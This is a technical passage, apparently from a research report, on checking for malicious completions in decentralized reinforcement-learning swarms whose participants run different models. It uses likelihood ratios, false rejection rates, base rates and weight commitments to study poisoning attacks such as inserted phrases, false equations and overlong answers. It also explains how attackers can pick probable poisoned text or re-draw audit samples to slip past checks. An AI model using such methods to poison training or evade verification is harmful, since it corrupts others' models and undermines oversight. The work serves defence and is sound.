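A mean ratio of 0.8955 implies a divergence of at least 0.110 nats per token. The smaller model typically gave a token about 90% of the probability that the larger one gave it. At this ratio, a 700-token answer that the larger model honestly produced would be 0.8955⁷⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁴, times as probable under the smaller model as under the larger one. For the smaller model's own answers, the same calculation gives a factor between 0.76 and 1.15, using the lowest and highest step averages.

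This is an illustrative calculation using an averaged ratio, and the result is very sensitive to the ratio chosen. The highest step average for the larger model's completions, 0.936, gives 9 × 10⁻²¹, and the lowest, 0.862, gives 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. All three results are so small that an absolute threshold on the ratio would be useless.

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) report ratios for individual completions in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*. They kept the models' weights fixed and scored 1,280 completions for each of two pairs of models. Their values also appear to be averages per token, since ratios for whole completions would be much further from 1.

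| Generator and learner | Median ratio | 99th percentile | Outside 0.8–1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.9104 | 0.9834 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 0.7466 | 0.9057 | 70% |

The median for the two Qwen models is close to what Zhang and colleagues found for a different Qwen pair. The gap between model families was much wider. At the median ratio of 0.7466 per token, a 700-token answer would be about 10⁸⁹ times less probable under the Phi model than under the Qwen model that wrote it. For both pairs, the ratio was below 1 for at least 99% of honest responses, meaning they were less probable under the other model.

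Most individual tokens, however, had similar probabilities under both models. The ratio of the two probabilities was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 80% of tokens in the Qwen pair and 68% in the Qwen–Phi pair, so a minority of tokens probably accounts for much of the gap.

### Which differences matter most?

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared many more models. They had each model score the same 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from a large text collection called the Pile. They subtracted each model's average score and each passage's average score, then estimated the divergence between two models as half the mean squared difference between their adjusted scores.

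| What differs | Median divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps of pretraining, late in the run | 0.011 |
| 1,000 steps of pretraining, early in the run | 0.067 |
| Random seed used in training | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning (before and after) | 0.40 |
| 8-bit quantisation (before and after) | 0.44 |
| Number of weights, same family | 0.48 |
| 4-bit quantisation (before and after) | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 |
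| Random pair of any types | 2.2 |

The rows come from different sets of models, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for pretraining, seeds and size come from Pythia, a family of models released with many intermediate versions. Within this family, divergence from the 410-million-parameter model rose steadily with the other model's size, from 0.28 at 1 billion parameters to 1.7 at 6.9 billion.

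Even models with the same architecture and training recipe differed by 0.12 bits per byte when they started from different random seeds. Over a passage of average length, that is about 117 bits, or a factor of roughly 10³⁵ in probability. Quantising a model to 8 bits had about as large an effect as fine-tuning it, so a participant who compresses the shared model to fit a smaller chip may be running a different model for the purposes of a check.

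These estimates are better for ranking differences than for predicting how a completion will score. If a token averages four bytes, Zhang and colleagues' ratio corresponds to only about 0.04 bits per byte, far less than the 0.28 between the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. This may be partly because people wrote the Pile passages, whereas the divergence is defined on the generator's own text. Many tokens in a maths solution are also almost determined by the previous ones, so two models will often agree on them.

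### How a rule for single tokens compounds

The logit check doesn't add up log-likelihoods, so a text can fall far short on total probability and still pass. But one token outside the reference model's top k is enough for a rejection, so the risk of a false rejection grows with length. If a share ε of honest tokens falls outside the top k, and these tokens occur independently, the *false rejection rate* (the share of honest completions that the check rejects) for n tokens is

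$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

| Honest tokens outside the top k | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 700 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 99.9% |

If one honest token in a thousand falls outside the limit, the check rejects about half of all honest 700-token answers. It rejects fewer than 1% of them only if no more than about one honest token in 70,000 falls outside the limit.

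The ε of 0.1% is an assumption, but not an unreasonably high one. With identical weights, Karvonen and colleagues found that rounding alone put about 0.05% of tokens outside the permitted set, though their set was smaller than the top 50. The table is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that unusual tokens occur independently. They probably cluster, since a model that writes one strange word may follow it with others, and the same number of unusual tokens would then fall in fewer completions.

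### How much do two models' choices overlap?

Research on *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, provides ways to measure this overlap. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the *overlap ratio* as the share of the k most probable tokens that the two models have in common at each position, averaged over positions. A low ratio means the two models concentrate their probability on different tokens.

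The overlap ratio can be misleading for a rank check because it counts all k tokens equally, while a sampler draws some much more often than others. Suppose the generator gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the reference model gives them 0.90, 0.03 and 0.07. With k = 2, the generator's top tokens are A and B, and the reference model's are A and C. The overlap ratio is 50%, but 97% of the generator's tokens would pass the check.

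*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, *overlap mass*, which is the total probability that a model gives to the tokens in both models' top-k sets. In the example, it is 0.95 for the generator. Overlap mass is a lower bound on the share of tokens that pass, because it omits tokens such as C that only the reference model ranks highly. The paper computes it with k = 16 on answers that teacher models wrote to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

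The overlap also changes as models train. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tracked the share of a teacher's top-k tokens that were also in the student's top k. With the paper's own training method, the share rose and then stayed stable. With a more common method and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, it rose early and then collapsed, even though the training was meant to make the student resemble the teacher. Participants in a swarm also keep training, so a limit that suits a pair of models at the start may reject many more honest completions later.

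*Speculative decoding*, a technique for generating text faster, provides another measure. A small *draft model* proposes several tokens, and a large *target model* checks them all in one pass. If q is the draft model's probability for a token and p the target model's, the target accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least as large as q. The average chance of acceptance at one position is therefore

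$$\sum_x q(x) \min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)$$

This is the area shared by the two models' probability charts when one is drawn over the other. It equals 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never choose the same token. For "So", "Thus" and "Hence", it is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. The rule therefore rejects 30% of the generator's tokens, even though all of them are among the reference model's top three.

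A target model can accept most of an output's tokens and still give the whole output a very low log-likelihood. By Pinsker's inequality, the overlap between the two models' distributions is at least 1 − √(KL/2). If the divergence were 0.11 nats per token, as the ratio of Zhang and colleagues suggests, the target model would accept at least 76% of tokens on average, but its total log-likelihood over 700 tokens would still be 77 nats lower than the generator's.

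In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) tested whether better text is accepted more often. They generated answers with GPT-4o and counted how many tokens Llama-3.1-405B accepted before the first rejection. Since GPT-4o's probabilities are not public, they used a simpler test that accepts a token only if it is Llama's most probable choice. On questions from three benchmarks for conversation, maths and programming, Llama accepted only about two tokens on average, as would be expected if each token independently had a two-thirds chance of being accepted. Human-written Wikipedia summaries also had many rejected tokens.

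Such a test is a rank check with k = 1, so it is much stricter than a limit of 50, and it doesn't distinguish rejected tokens ranked second from those ranked hundredth. Still, it shows that a strong model's answers can fail quickly under another strong model. When Bachmann and colleagues used the large Llama model to draft for the 8B one, the 8B model accepted slightly fewer tokens than the large model did when the roles were reversed, even though the large model's drafts were better. They conclude that acceptance does not improve with draft quality.

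The type of task also affects how improbable honest outputs look. In *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, Abdellatif (2026) had TinyLlama-1.1B draft nearly 100,000 tokens for a compressed version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 200 prompts. The type of task predicted acceptance better than how far ahead the draft model was guessing. Entropy correlated only weakly with acceptance (−0.20 to −0.15), and chat had both the highest entropy and the highest acceptance rate. A receiver who sets a threshold using maths answers therefore can't assume it will suit chat, even with the same pair of models.

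### Different tokenizers

A receiver with a different tokenizer may split "algorithm" into "alg" and "orithm" where the generator had "al", "go" and "rithm". The receiver's model can still score the new tokens and compute a total log-likelihood.

Averages per token need more care because different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found a 4% difference between the Qwen and Llama tokenizers, or about 28 tokens in a 700-token solution. If both models give such a solution a log-likelihood of −350, the average is −0.500 per token for 700 tokens and −0.481 for 728, so the per-token ratio is 1.019 instead of 1. Zhang and colleagues consider this difference negligible, and it is small compared with a ratio of 0.8955. It could be larger in a language or type of text that one tokenizer splits much more finely.

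Ranks are harder to carry over to another model. When a generator samples from its top 50 tokens, each token it picks is in that set, but the pieces another tokenizer makes from the same text may not be in the receiver's top 50. For example, "alg" may rank low in the receiver's model where "al" would have ranked high in the generator's.

To allow token-by-token comparisons, Liu and colleagues match the probabilities word by word. They add up the generator's log-probabilities for all the tokens in a word and divide the sum equally among the learner's tokens for that word. Suppose the generator splits "algorithm" into three tokens and the learner splits it into two. If the generator's log-probabilities are −0.1, −0.3 and −0.8, the sum is −1.2, and each of the learner's tokens gets −0.6. In a test with Qwen and Phi models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, this method's error was below 0.03%, compared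 with about 100% when the values were copied position by position.

The method at first failed on Chinese and similar scripts, which don't put spaces between words. It treated whole sentences as single words, and the error exceeded 120%. Matching by character reduced the error to less than 1%. These errors measure only how well the conversion preserves the generator's scores, not whether the two models agree. The sender also has to supply the generator's log-probabilities. Receivers in SAPO don't get these, so they can't compute an importance ratio.

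### Old versions of the same model

Even when all participants are supposed to run the same model, some may have an older version. In INTELLECT-2, the volunteers' weights were at least two training steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues updated the weights eight times per step, so the volunteers' model was about 16 updates behind the current one.

In a preliminary experiment with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, a delay of up to four steps did no apparent harm to training, and rewards rose just as fast as with no delay. When checking a completion, a verifier who has kept the old weights can test it against the model that produced it, but one who has only the current weights has to test it against a slightly different model.

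A few updates change a model's probabilities only slightly. Zhang and colleagues found ratios close to 1 for a model's own completions when comparing the current weights with those from the start of the same training step. The ratios were not exactly 1 because the earlier weights could be one update older. Kishino and colleagues found that over longer periods a model's probabilities change much more slowly than its weights. Late in Pythia's pretraining, the squared distance between two versions' weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them, but the divergence between their probabilities grew with only about the 0.2th power of that number. Ten times as many steps increased the divergence by a factor of only about 1.6. Kishino and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where the divergence may grow faster because updates push the model towards particular answers.

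In SAPO, where each participant's model develops separately, a receiver has no earlier version of its own model that matches the sender's current one.

A total log-likelihood changes little when the versions differ only slightly. A rank limit is more sensitive, because a tiny change in probability can move a token from 50th to 51st place. If this happened to one honest token in 10,000, the logit check would reject about 7% of honest 700-token completions.

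## How strongly does an improbable or irreproducible output suggest malice?

Blagoev and colleagues point out that when participants run different models, a receiver would need a copy of every model to check log-probabilities, which they consider infeasible. Without those copies, an improbable or irreproducible completion isn't necessarily malicious. A failed check might still be evidence of malice, and by Bayes' rule the strength of that evidence depends on how often malicious completions fail the check compared with honest ones.

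### Bayes' rule for a failed check

Let π be the share of completions that are malicious, a the share of malicious completions that fail the check, and b the false rejection rate. The probability that a failed completion is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\, b}$$

The rule is simpler when written as odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{fail})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{fail})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{a}{b}$$

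The first factor on the right is the odds of malice before the check. The second, a/b, is the *likelihood ratio*, the number by which a failure multiplies those odds. If 90% of malicious completions fail a check and 90% of honest ones do too, the result doesn't change the odds.

Suppose that 5% of completions are malicious and that 90% of these fail the check. (All the rates in this example are invented.) Of 10,000 completions, 500 are malicious and 450 of those fail. If everyone runs the same model and 0.1% of the 9,500 honest completions fail, that adds about 10 failures, and a failed completion has about a 98% chance of being malicious. If the models differ and 50% of honest completions fail, that adds 4,750 failures instead, and the chance drops to about 9%, even though the check still catches the same 450 malicious completions.

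The second result is slightly useful. A failure raises the probability of malice from 5% to 9%, and a pass lowers it to 1%. But a receiver who rejects every failed completion discards about 11 honest ones for each malicious one.

In this example, a failed completion is more likely malicious than honest only if a/b is above 19, which requires that fewer than about 4.7% of honest completions fail. If unusual tokens occur independently, a rank limit meets this requirement for 700-token answers only when at most one honest token in about 14,000 falls outside the limit.

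Participants in a homogeneous system have agreed to run a particular model. An output that is improbable under that model, or that the model can't reproduce, suggests that somebody has broken the agreement, although the cause may be a wrong setting. Participants in a heterogeneous system haven't agreed to write what the receiver's model would write, so such an output doesn't suggest a broken agreement.

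### Failed regeneration

Blagoev and colleagues did not measure the false rejection rate for exact regeneration between different models, but a rough calculation puts it close to 100%. Suppose that two different models with the same seed chose the same token 95% of the time, which is the rate Karvonen and colleagues found for one model merely running on different software. The chance that 300 tokens would all match is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 million. Even if every malicious completion failed, the likelihood ratio for a failure would be only 1.0000002, and a 5% probability of malice would stay at 5%.

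Even with a matching rate of 99%, a failure would raise the probability of malice from 5% to at most 5.2%. A failure is strong evidence only if honest completions almost never fail, as with exact re-execution of a shared model.

Very short outputs are an exception. If a participant submits only the number 24, most good models will reproduce it. But then a mismatch mainly shows that the answer is wrong, which the reward rule detects anyway.

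### The wrong model in the denominator

The exact probability of a text carries more information than a pass or a failure, so a receiver might apply Bayes' rule to that probability directly. This requires the likelihood ratio m(x)/q(x) for a text x, but the receiver usually knows neither m(x), the probability that a malicious participant would submit x, nor q(x), the probability that an honest generator would write it.

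If the receiver puts its own model's p(x) in the denominator instead of q(x), it multiplies the true ratio by q(x)/p(x). At the average ratio that Zhang and colleagues measured between two Qwen models, this error is a factor of about 3 × 10³³ for a 700-token answer, which would make an honest participant look almost certainly guilty.

### Probable outputs can be malicious

A high probability under the reference model isn't a good reason to trust a completion either. False equations and overlong solutions can pass a probability check even when all participants have identical weights. When the weights differ, the attacker's changes may also be smaller than the ordinary differences between honest models.

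At 0.11 nats per token, running a different model lowers the score of an honest 300-token answer by about 33 nats. Writing 5 instead of 4 after "2 + 2 =" lowers the score by only about 3 nats if the reference model would write 5 once in 21 times. Even an irrelevant phrase that lowered it by 30 nats would have a smaller effect than the change of model.

An attacker can also start from ordinary model output. Blagoev and colleagues tested attackers who didn't know the correct answers. These attackers generated several solutions to each problem, assumed the most common answer was correct, and submitted a response that gave that answer and also served their purpose. The irrelevant-phrase and excessive-length attacks worked about as well as when the attackers had the answers. If the reference model is public, attackers can use it to generate many harmful completions, then submit the most probable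 one.

This can push the likelihood ratio below 1. Suppose that only 10% of malicious completions now fail, while 50% of honest ones still do. About 1% of failed completions would then be malicious, so a receiver that rejected all failures would raise the malicious share of its training data from 5% to almost 9%.

### Likelihood as a test for anomalies

*Anomaly detection*, which tries to recognise unusual data, faces a similar problem. An obvious method is to train a model on normal data and flag anything to which the model assigns a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this method on image models by training each model on one collection of images and measuring the likelihood it assigned to another.

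| Training images | New images of the same kind | Images of another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

The figures are in bits per dimension, and a lower number means a higher likelihood. The model trained on images of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in three types of model, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to animals and vehicles.

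For one of these types, they attribute the effect to the mean and variance of the data and the shape of the model's likelihood function. The experiments used images, but very predictable text can also score higher than the model's own text, as did the output of the generator that always wrote "Thus".

One proposed remedy is a *typicality test*, which accepts data only if its average log-likelihood is close to the model's usual average. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about ten tails, so the test would flag all heads. A receiver could use the test to catch suspiciously probable text, but it would not help honest participants with different models, because their text often scores far below the receiver's average.

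Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem would remain even if the model were perfect, whereas other researchers blamed inaccurate models. For continuous data, a likelihood is a *density*, meaning probability per unit of length, area or volume, and it depends on how one measures the data. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1. Measured by side length, all squares have the same density. Measured by area, a square with side 0.1 has ten times the density of a square with side 1. A test based on density would therefore treat large squares as less normal than small ones if it used area, but not if it used side length.

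Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can give points almost any density. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness.

A text has an actual probability, which stays the same under any reversible encoding, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to text. But Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar ambiguity arises in deciding which texts count as the same. Suppose a model writes a correct solution 99% of the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, and one particular wrong solution 1% of the time, always in the same words. Each correct text has a probability of 0.099%, so the wrong one is about ten times as probable as any of them.

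Le Lan and Dinh find it more promising to compare two densities, one for normal data and one for anomalies. The ratio of the two densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, and it is the same kind of comparison as in Bayes' rule, but the user has to specify what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh cite a study from about the same time which showed that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified kind of anomaly. That study nevertheless attributed the results of Nalisnick and colleagues to inaccurate models. It assumed that normal and anomalous data never overlap, which Le Lan and Dinh doubt, since even slight noise would make them overlap.

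An inserted phrase, a false equation and excessive length change the probability of a text in different ways, and only some of them produce a low log-likelihood. A receiver therefore has to interpret a score with a particular kind of attack in mind.

### Base rates

If malicious completions are rare, even a good check can produce mostly false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) shows this for programs that detect break-ins on computer networks. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick people who do.

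Axelsson assumes that a small computer network produces a million log entries and has two attempted intrusions each day. If each intrusion affects ten entries, 2 entries in 100,000 belong to an intrusion.

| Intrusions detected | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

A higher false alarm rate makes an alarm far less trustworthy, while missing 30% of the intrusions has little effect. Axelsson expects people to soon ignore a system in which half the alarms are false. He bases this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as thoroughly as correct ones.

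In a swarm, the malicious share could be much larger than in Axelsson's network. It was 25% in Blagoev and colleagues' main experiments, but nobody knows what it would be in an open system with thousands of volunteers. The next table gives the probability that a failed completion is malicious, again assuming that 90% of malicious completions fail.

| Honest completions that fail | 0.1% malicious | 5% malicious | 25% malicious |
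|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 8% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 32% | 75% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 9% | 38% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5% | 25% |

If only one completion in a thousand is malicious, failing the check does not prove malice, even with a false rejection rate of 0.1%. If half of all honest completions fail, most failed completions are honest even when a quarter of all completions are malicious. In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the check doesn't change the probabilities.

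### What a false rejection costs

Whether to reject a completion also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If accepting a malicious completion does c times as much harm as losing an honest one, rejecting a completion is worthwhile when c is greater than the odds that it is honest. In the first example, where 50% of honest completions fail the check, those odds are about 11 to 1 for a completion that fails and 95 to 1 for one that passes. The receiver should therefore accept everything if c is below 11, reject everything if c is above 95, and use the check only in between. With a false rejection rate of 0.1%, the check is useful over a much wider range, from about 0.02 to 190.

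The value of c is hard to estimate because the harm doesn't simply grow with the number of malicious completions. Blagoev and colleagues found that when each participant chose its own prompts, the false-equation attack was only slightly less successful with a smaller share of malicious participants. Catching some of the poisoned completions may therefore do little to reduce the harm.

Some honest completions also matter more to training than others. If a check removes the only correct completion in a group of 12, the model learns nothing from that group. If six are correct, losing one does much less damage.

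For example, suppose a check removes half of all honest completions at random. If the models solve a problem 2% of the time, the share of 12-completion groups that produce an update falls from about 22% to 11%. If they solve it half the time, the share falls only from almost 100% to 94%. False rejections therefore do the most harm early in training or on hard problems, where correct answers are rare. They do even more harm if correct answers look more unusual to the receiver than wrong ones.

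Experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that a model can benefit from an unusual training partner. Their method, Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Policy Optimization (HACPO), trains different models on each other's completions and adjusts for differences in their ability and token probabilities. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 0.601 on seven maths benchmarks after training with the weaker Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared with 0.575 after training alone with twice as many completions of its own.

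In this experiment, the smaller model had a higher success rate than the larger one on 627 of 7,424 problems (8.4%). For some problems, only the smaller model produced a correct solution. Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence that a weaker model can supply information that the stronger one lacks, though they did not measure how much these solutions contributed to the improvement.

Chance may explain some of the 627 cases, since each model normally produced only eight completions per problem in these experiments. If the smaller model solved every problem 60% of the time and the larger one 80%, the smaller would still produce more correct completions on about 12% of problems by chance. But a lucky solution can be just as useful for training as one that the smaller model finds regularly.

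HACPO also gives less weight to completions that are improbable for the learner, without rejecting them. If the average ratio per token, s, is below 1, the method multiplies it by s^α, so a larger α reduces it more. With α = 1, a ratio of 0.9 becomes 0.81. Results on the MATH-500 benchmark were as follows.

| α | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 0.664 | 0.792 |
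| 2 | 0.654 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.770 |

Some reduction helped both models, but more was not consistently better. Zhang and colleagues explain that a larger α makes training more stable but also removes some of what the model could learn. The experiment involved no attackers, so it gives a reason unrelated to malice for being cautious with improbable text.

### When extreme improbability does count

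A completion that is, say, 10¹⁷ times less probable than usual should raise suspicion only if malicious completions are that improbable more often than honest ones are.

In the earlier example of two models that choose between "So", "Thus" and "Hence", the reference model's scores for its own 200-token texts have a standard deviation of about 8 nats. Suppose that poisoning lowers a text's score by 30 nats, and that a receiver gets a completion that scores 40 nats below its model's average.

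If the sender runs the same model, honest texts very rarely score so low, whereas poisoned ones average 30 nats below. If the scores are normally distributed, this score is more than 100,000 times as likely for a poisoned text as for an honest one. If the sender runs the other model, honest texts average 41.6 nats below and poisoned ones 71.6, so the same score is about 17,000 times as likely for an honest text as for a poisoned one.

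The receiver therefore has to know how honest completions from the sender's model usually score. If it doesn't know which model the sender uses, it has to allow for all plausible ones. An honest 700-token answer loses about 77 nats at the average ratio for Zhang and colleagues' two Qwen models, and about 205 nats at the median ratio that Liu and colleagues found between a Qwen and a Phi model. A limit loose enough for the second pair would let an attacker using the first pair's generator add about 128 nats of improbable text.

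A completion that scores far below what any honest model normally produces is stronger evidence of malice, but such a score can have innocent causes, such as an answer in another language, an unusual format or a damaged file. If 0.1% of honest completions and 1% of malicious ones score this low, the likelihood ratio is 10. If 5% of all completions are malicious, the probability that a completion with such a score is malicious is then about 34%, however small the text's own probability is.

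Extreme improbability suggests malice most strongly when the receiver has measured honest completions from the same model on the same kind of task, can rule out innocent causes, and has reason to expect an attack that produces such scores. It may also help to look at which parts of the text are improbable. Two honest models may assign different probabilities to many words in a solution to the ticket problem, but presumably both would give "All hail to the thief" a tiny probability there.

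## Which verification schemes fail without a common model, and do declared weights restore them?

A receiver can judge whether a score is unusual for an honest participant only if it knows that participant's model. Most verification schemes avoid this by assuming that all participants run the same model. The table shows what happens when an honest participant's model differs from the verifier's.

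| Family of schemes | What the verifier compares | What the reference model must share with the generator | Result for an honest participant with a different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood (logit check) | The rank or probability of each token | Weights | One token outside the limit is enough to fail |
| Shared-seed comparison (Token-DiFR) | Submitted tokens and its own choices with the same seed | Weights and sampling settings | Many choices differ, so the average divergence is too high |
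| Activation fingerprints (TOPLOC) | The largest activations | Weights and number format | Almost no activations match |
| Re-execution (EigenAI) | The whole output, byte by byte | Weights, settings, seed and exact arithmetic | The rerun produces another text |
| Statistical audits of model providers | Many answers from a provider and many from a trusted copy | Weights of the advertised model | The two sets of answers differ, even if both are harmless |

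The last family serves customers who want to know whether a company really runs the model it advertises.

Activation fingerprints are the least tolerant of a different model. When Ong and colleagues checked text from Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B version, or vice versa, all 128 exponents in the fingerprint differed. Text from Gemma 2 9B failed even earlier, because it contained tokens from Gemma's larger vocabulary that the other models lack. The number format can matter even when the weights are the same. A verifier calculating in 32 bits rejected all text from honest 16-bit runs, while a 16-bit verifier accepted text from 32-bit runs.

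All these schemes correctly detect that two models differ. In a heterogeneous swarm, everybody knows that already.

### Declaring the weights in advance

The schemes can work again if the verifier uses the participant's own model as the reference. Each participant must then declare its weights before submitting anything. It can do this by publishing a *hash*, a short string that a fixed formula computes from a file. In practice, nobody can find two different files with the same hash, so the published hash is a *commitment* that ties the participant to one set of weights without revealing them.

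An audit could go as follows.

1. **Commitment.** Before the round, each participant publishes a hash of its current weights and settings. It then submits its completions with their seeds.
2. **Sampling.** After the submissions close, a random draw selects completions for checking.
3. **Retrieval.** The verifier downloads the weights of the participants concerned and compares them with the published hashes.
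4. **Rerun.** The verifier runs the selected prompts and completions through those weights, and applies Token-DiFR, a fingerprint or exact re-execution.
5. **Dispute.** If the participant contests the result, other parties repeat the calculation.

Declaring only a hash of the weights is not enough. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), which describes a system for proving parts of a model's computation, notes that the declaration must also cover the tokenizer, the rule for choosing tokens, the software version and other details. Otherwise, a participant could explain a mismatch by claiming afterwards to have used different settings.

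The draw also has to come after the commitment, from a source the participant can't influence. If the draw depends only on data the participant supplies, a cheat can change the data slightly and draw again until the sample misses the false parts. Lim and Yong tried this on GPT-2, a small language model, with two false parts among 25. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and even when the sample contained ten parts, a cheat needed only three attempts on average.

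They therefore recommend taking the random number from an outside source and accepting only one commitment per task. A participant could still refuse to hand over its weights after an unlucky draw, so the rules would have to penalise refusal.

*Verde* (2025) describes a way to resolve disputes with less computation than rerunning the whole program. When two parties run the same program and get different results, a referee finds the first operation at which they diverge and recalculates only that one. The referee can identify the false result as long as one of the two parties is honest. According to Gensyn's announcement of Verde, this only works if honest machines always get the same result. The method therefore relies on Verde's reproducible operators.

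Alves and colleagues also give EigenAI a lightweight stage before any formal challenge, in which a small random group of verifiers can repeat a request without imposing a penalty.

### Is it feasible to keep every participant's model?

Blagoev and colleagues reject log-probability checks for heterogeneous swarms because a receiver would need a copy of every participant's model. A model with 1.5 billion weights, the size in their main experiments, takes 3 GB at two bytes per weight. A thousand such models take 3 TB, and their weights change every round.

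Disks that hold 3 TB are affordable, but downloading that much at one gigabit per second takes almost seven hours. Training would nearly stop if every participant had to do this every round. The objection is therefore right for a receiver that wants to check everyone all the time.

A verifier doesn't have to check everything, though. Suppose that a swarm's output includes 60 bad completions and that the verifier checks each completion with a probability of 5%. The chance that it checks at least one bad completion is

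$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

This is also the chance of catching one if the check detects every bad completion it is run on. In the first version of the paper by Blagoev and colleagues, the logit check caught only 21.5% of false equations. At that detection rate, the chance would fall to about 48%.

Sampling completions saves computing time but very few downloads. In those experiments, each participant supplied 96 completions per round. A 5% sample has more than a 99% chance of including at least one of a given participant's completions, so the verifier would still need to download about 993 of the thousand models.

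Drawing 50 participants and checking many completions from each requires less downloading. Their models total 150 GB, which takes 20 minutes to download at the same speed. If the 60 bad completions come from 60 different participants, the draw includes at least one of those participants about 96% of the time. But if one participant wrote all 60, the draw misses that participant 95% of the time.

| Rounds | Chance that the draw has picked a lone attacker at least once |
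|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |
| 60 | 95% |

The irrelevant phrase appeared in almost every completion after only 40 iterations, so these audits might find the attacker too late. The receivers would then have to remove the attacker and restore weights from before the attack.

The participants could instead share the work, each auditing one other per round. Everyone would be audited every round, and nobody would download more than 3 GB, which takes four minutes at 100 megabits per second. Auditors may be malicious too, so each model could have three, assigned at random. Each participant would then download up to 9 GB. If 25% of participants were malicious, all three auditors of a model would be malicious about 1.6% of the time.

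Keeping every model is therefore impractical for a single receiver, and also unnecessary, at least with models this small. But a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB and takes 19 minutes to download at one gigabit per second.

Rare audits also need large penalties. Lim and Yong give the condition for a participant who cares only about money:

$$a\,p\,F > g$$

Here a is the probability of an audit, p the probability that the audit detects the cheating, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating. If the probability of an audit is 5% and audits always detect cheating, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain. This can deter a provider who cheats to save computing time, but somebody who wants to spoil other people's models may be willing to lose the deposit.

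### Weights that change every round

In SAPO, every participant trains after each round, so a commitment is soon out of date. Each participant would have to publish a new hash before generating its next completions and keep the old weights until nobody can demand an audit of them. Keeping five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 15 GB.

Timing also matters for security, because a participant that can choose its weights after seeing the questions can train a model to give particular poisoned answers to just those questions. Publishing the hash of the weights before the questions are revealed prevents this when the questions come from outside. It helps less in vertical training, where participants choose their own questions.

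*Adapters* are much smaller than full models. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training changes only two small matrices next to each large one. The model adds a scaled product of the two to the original matrix W₀:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The *rank* r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, A and B together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many.

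*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) used adapters of about 80 MB for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, whose full weights take up roughly 14 to 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. A verifier who already has the original model could download a thousand such adapters in about 11 minutes at one gigabit per second. This largely removes the objection about storage, but it also removes much of the variety, since all participants have to start from the same model. A swarm that mixes Qwen and Llama models would need a separate base model for each family, and participants who retrain all their weights couldn't use this shortcut.

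### Trusted hardware for secret weights

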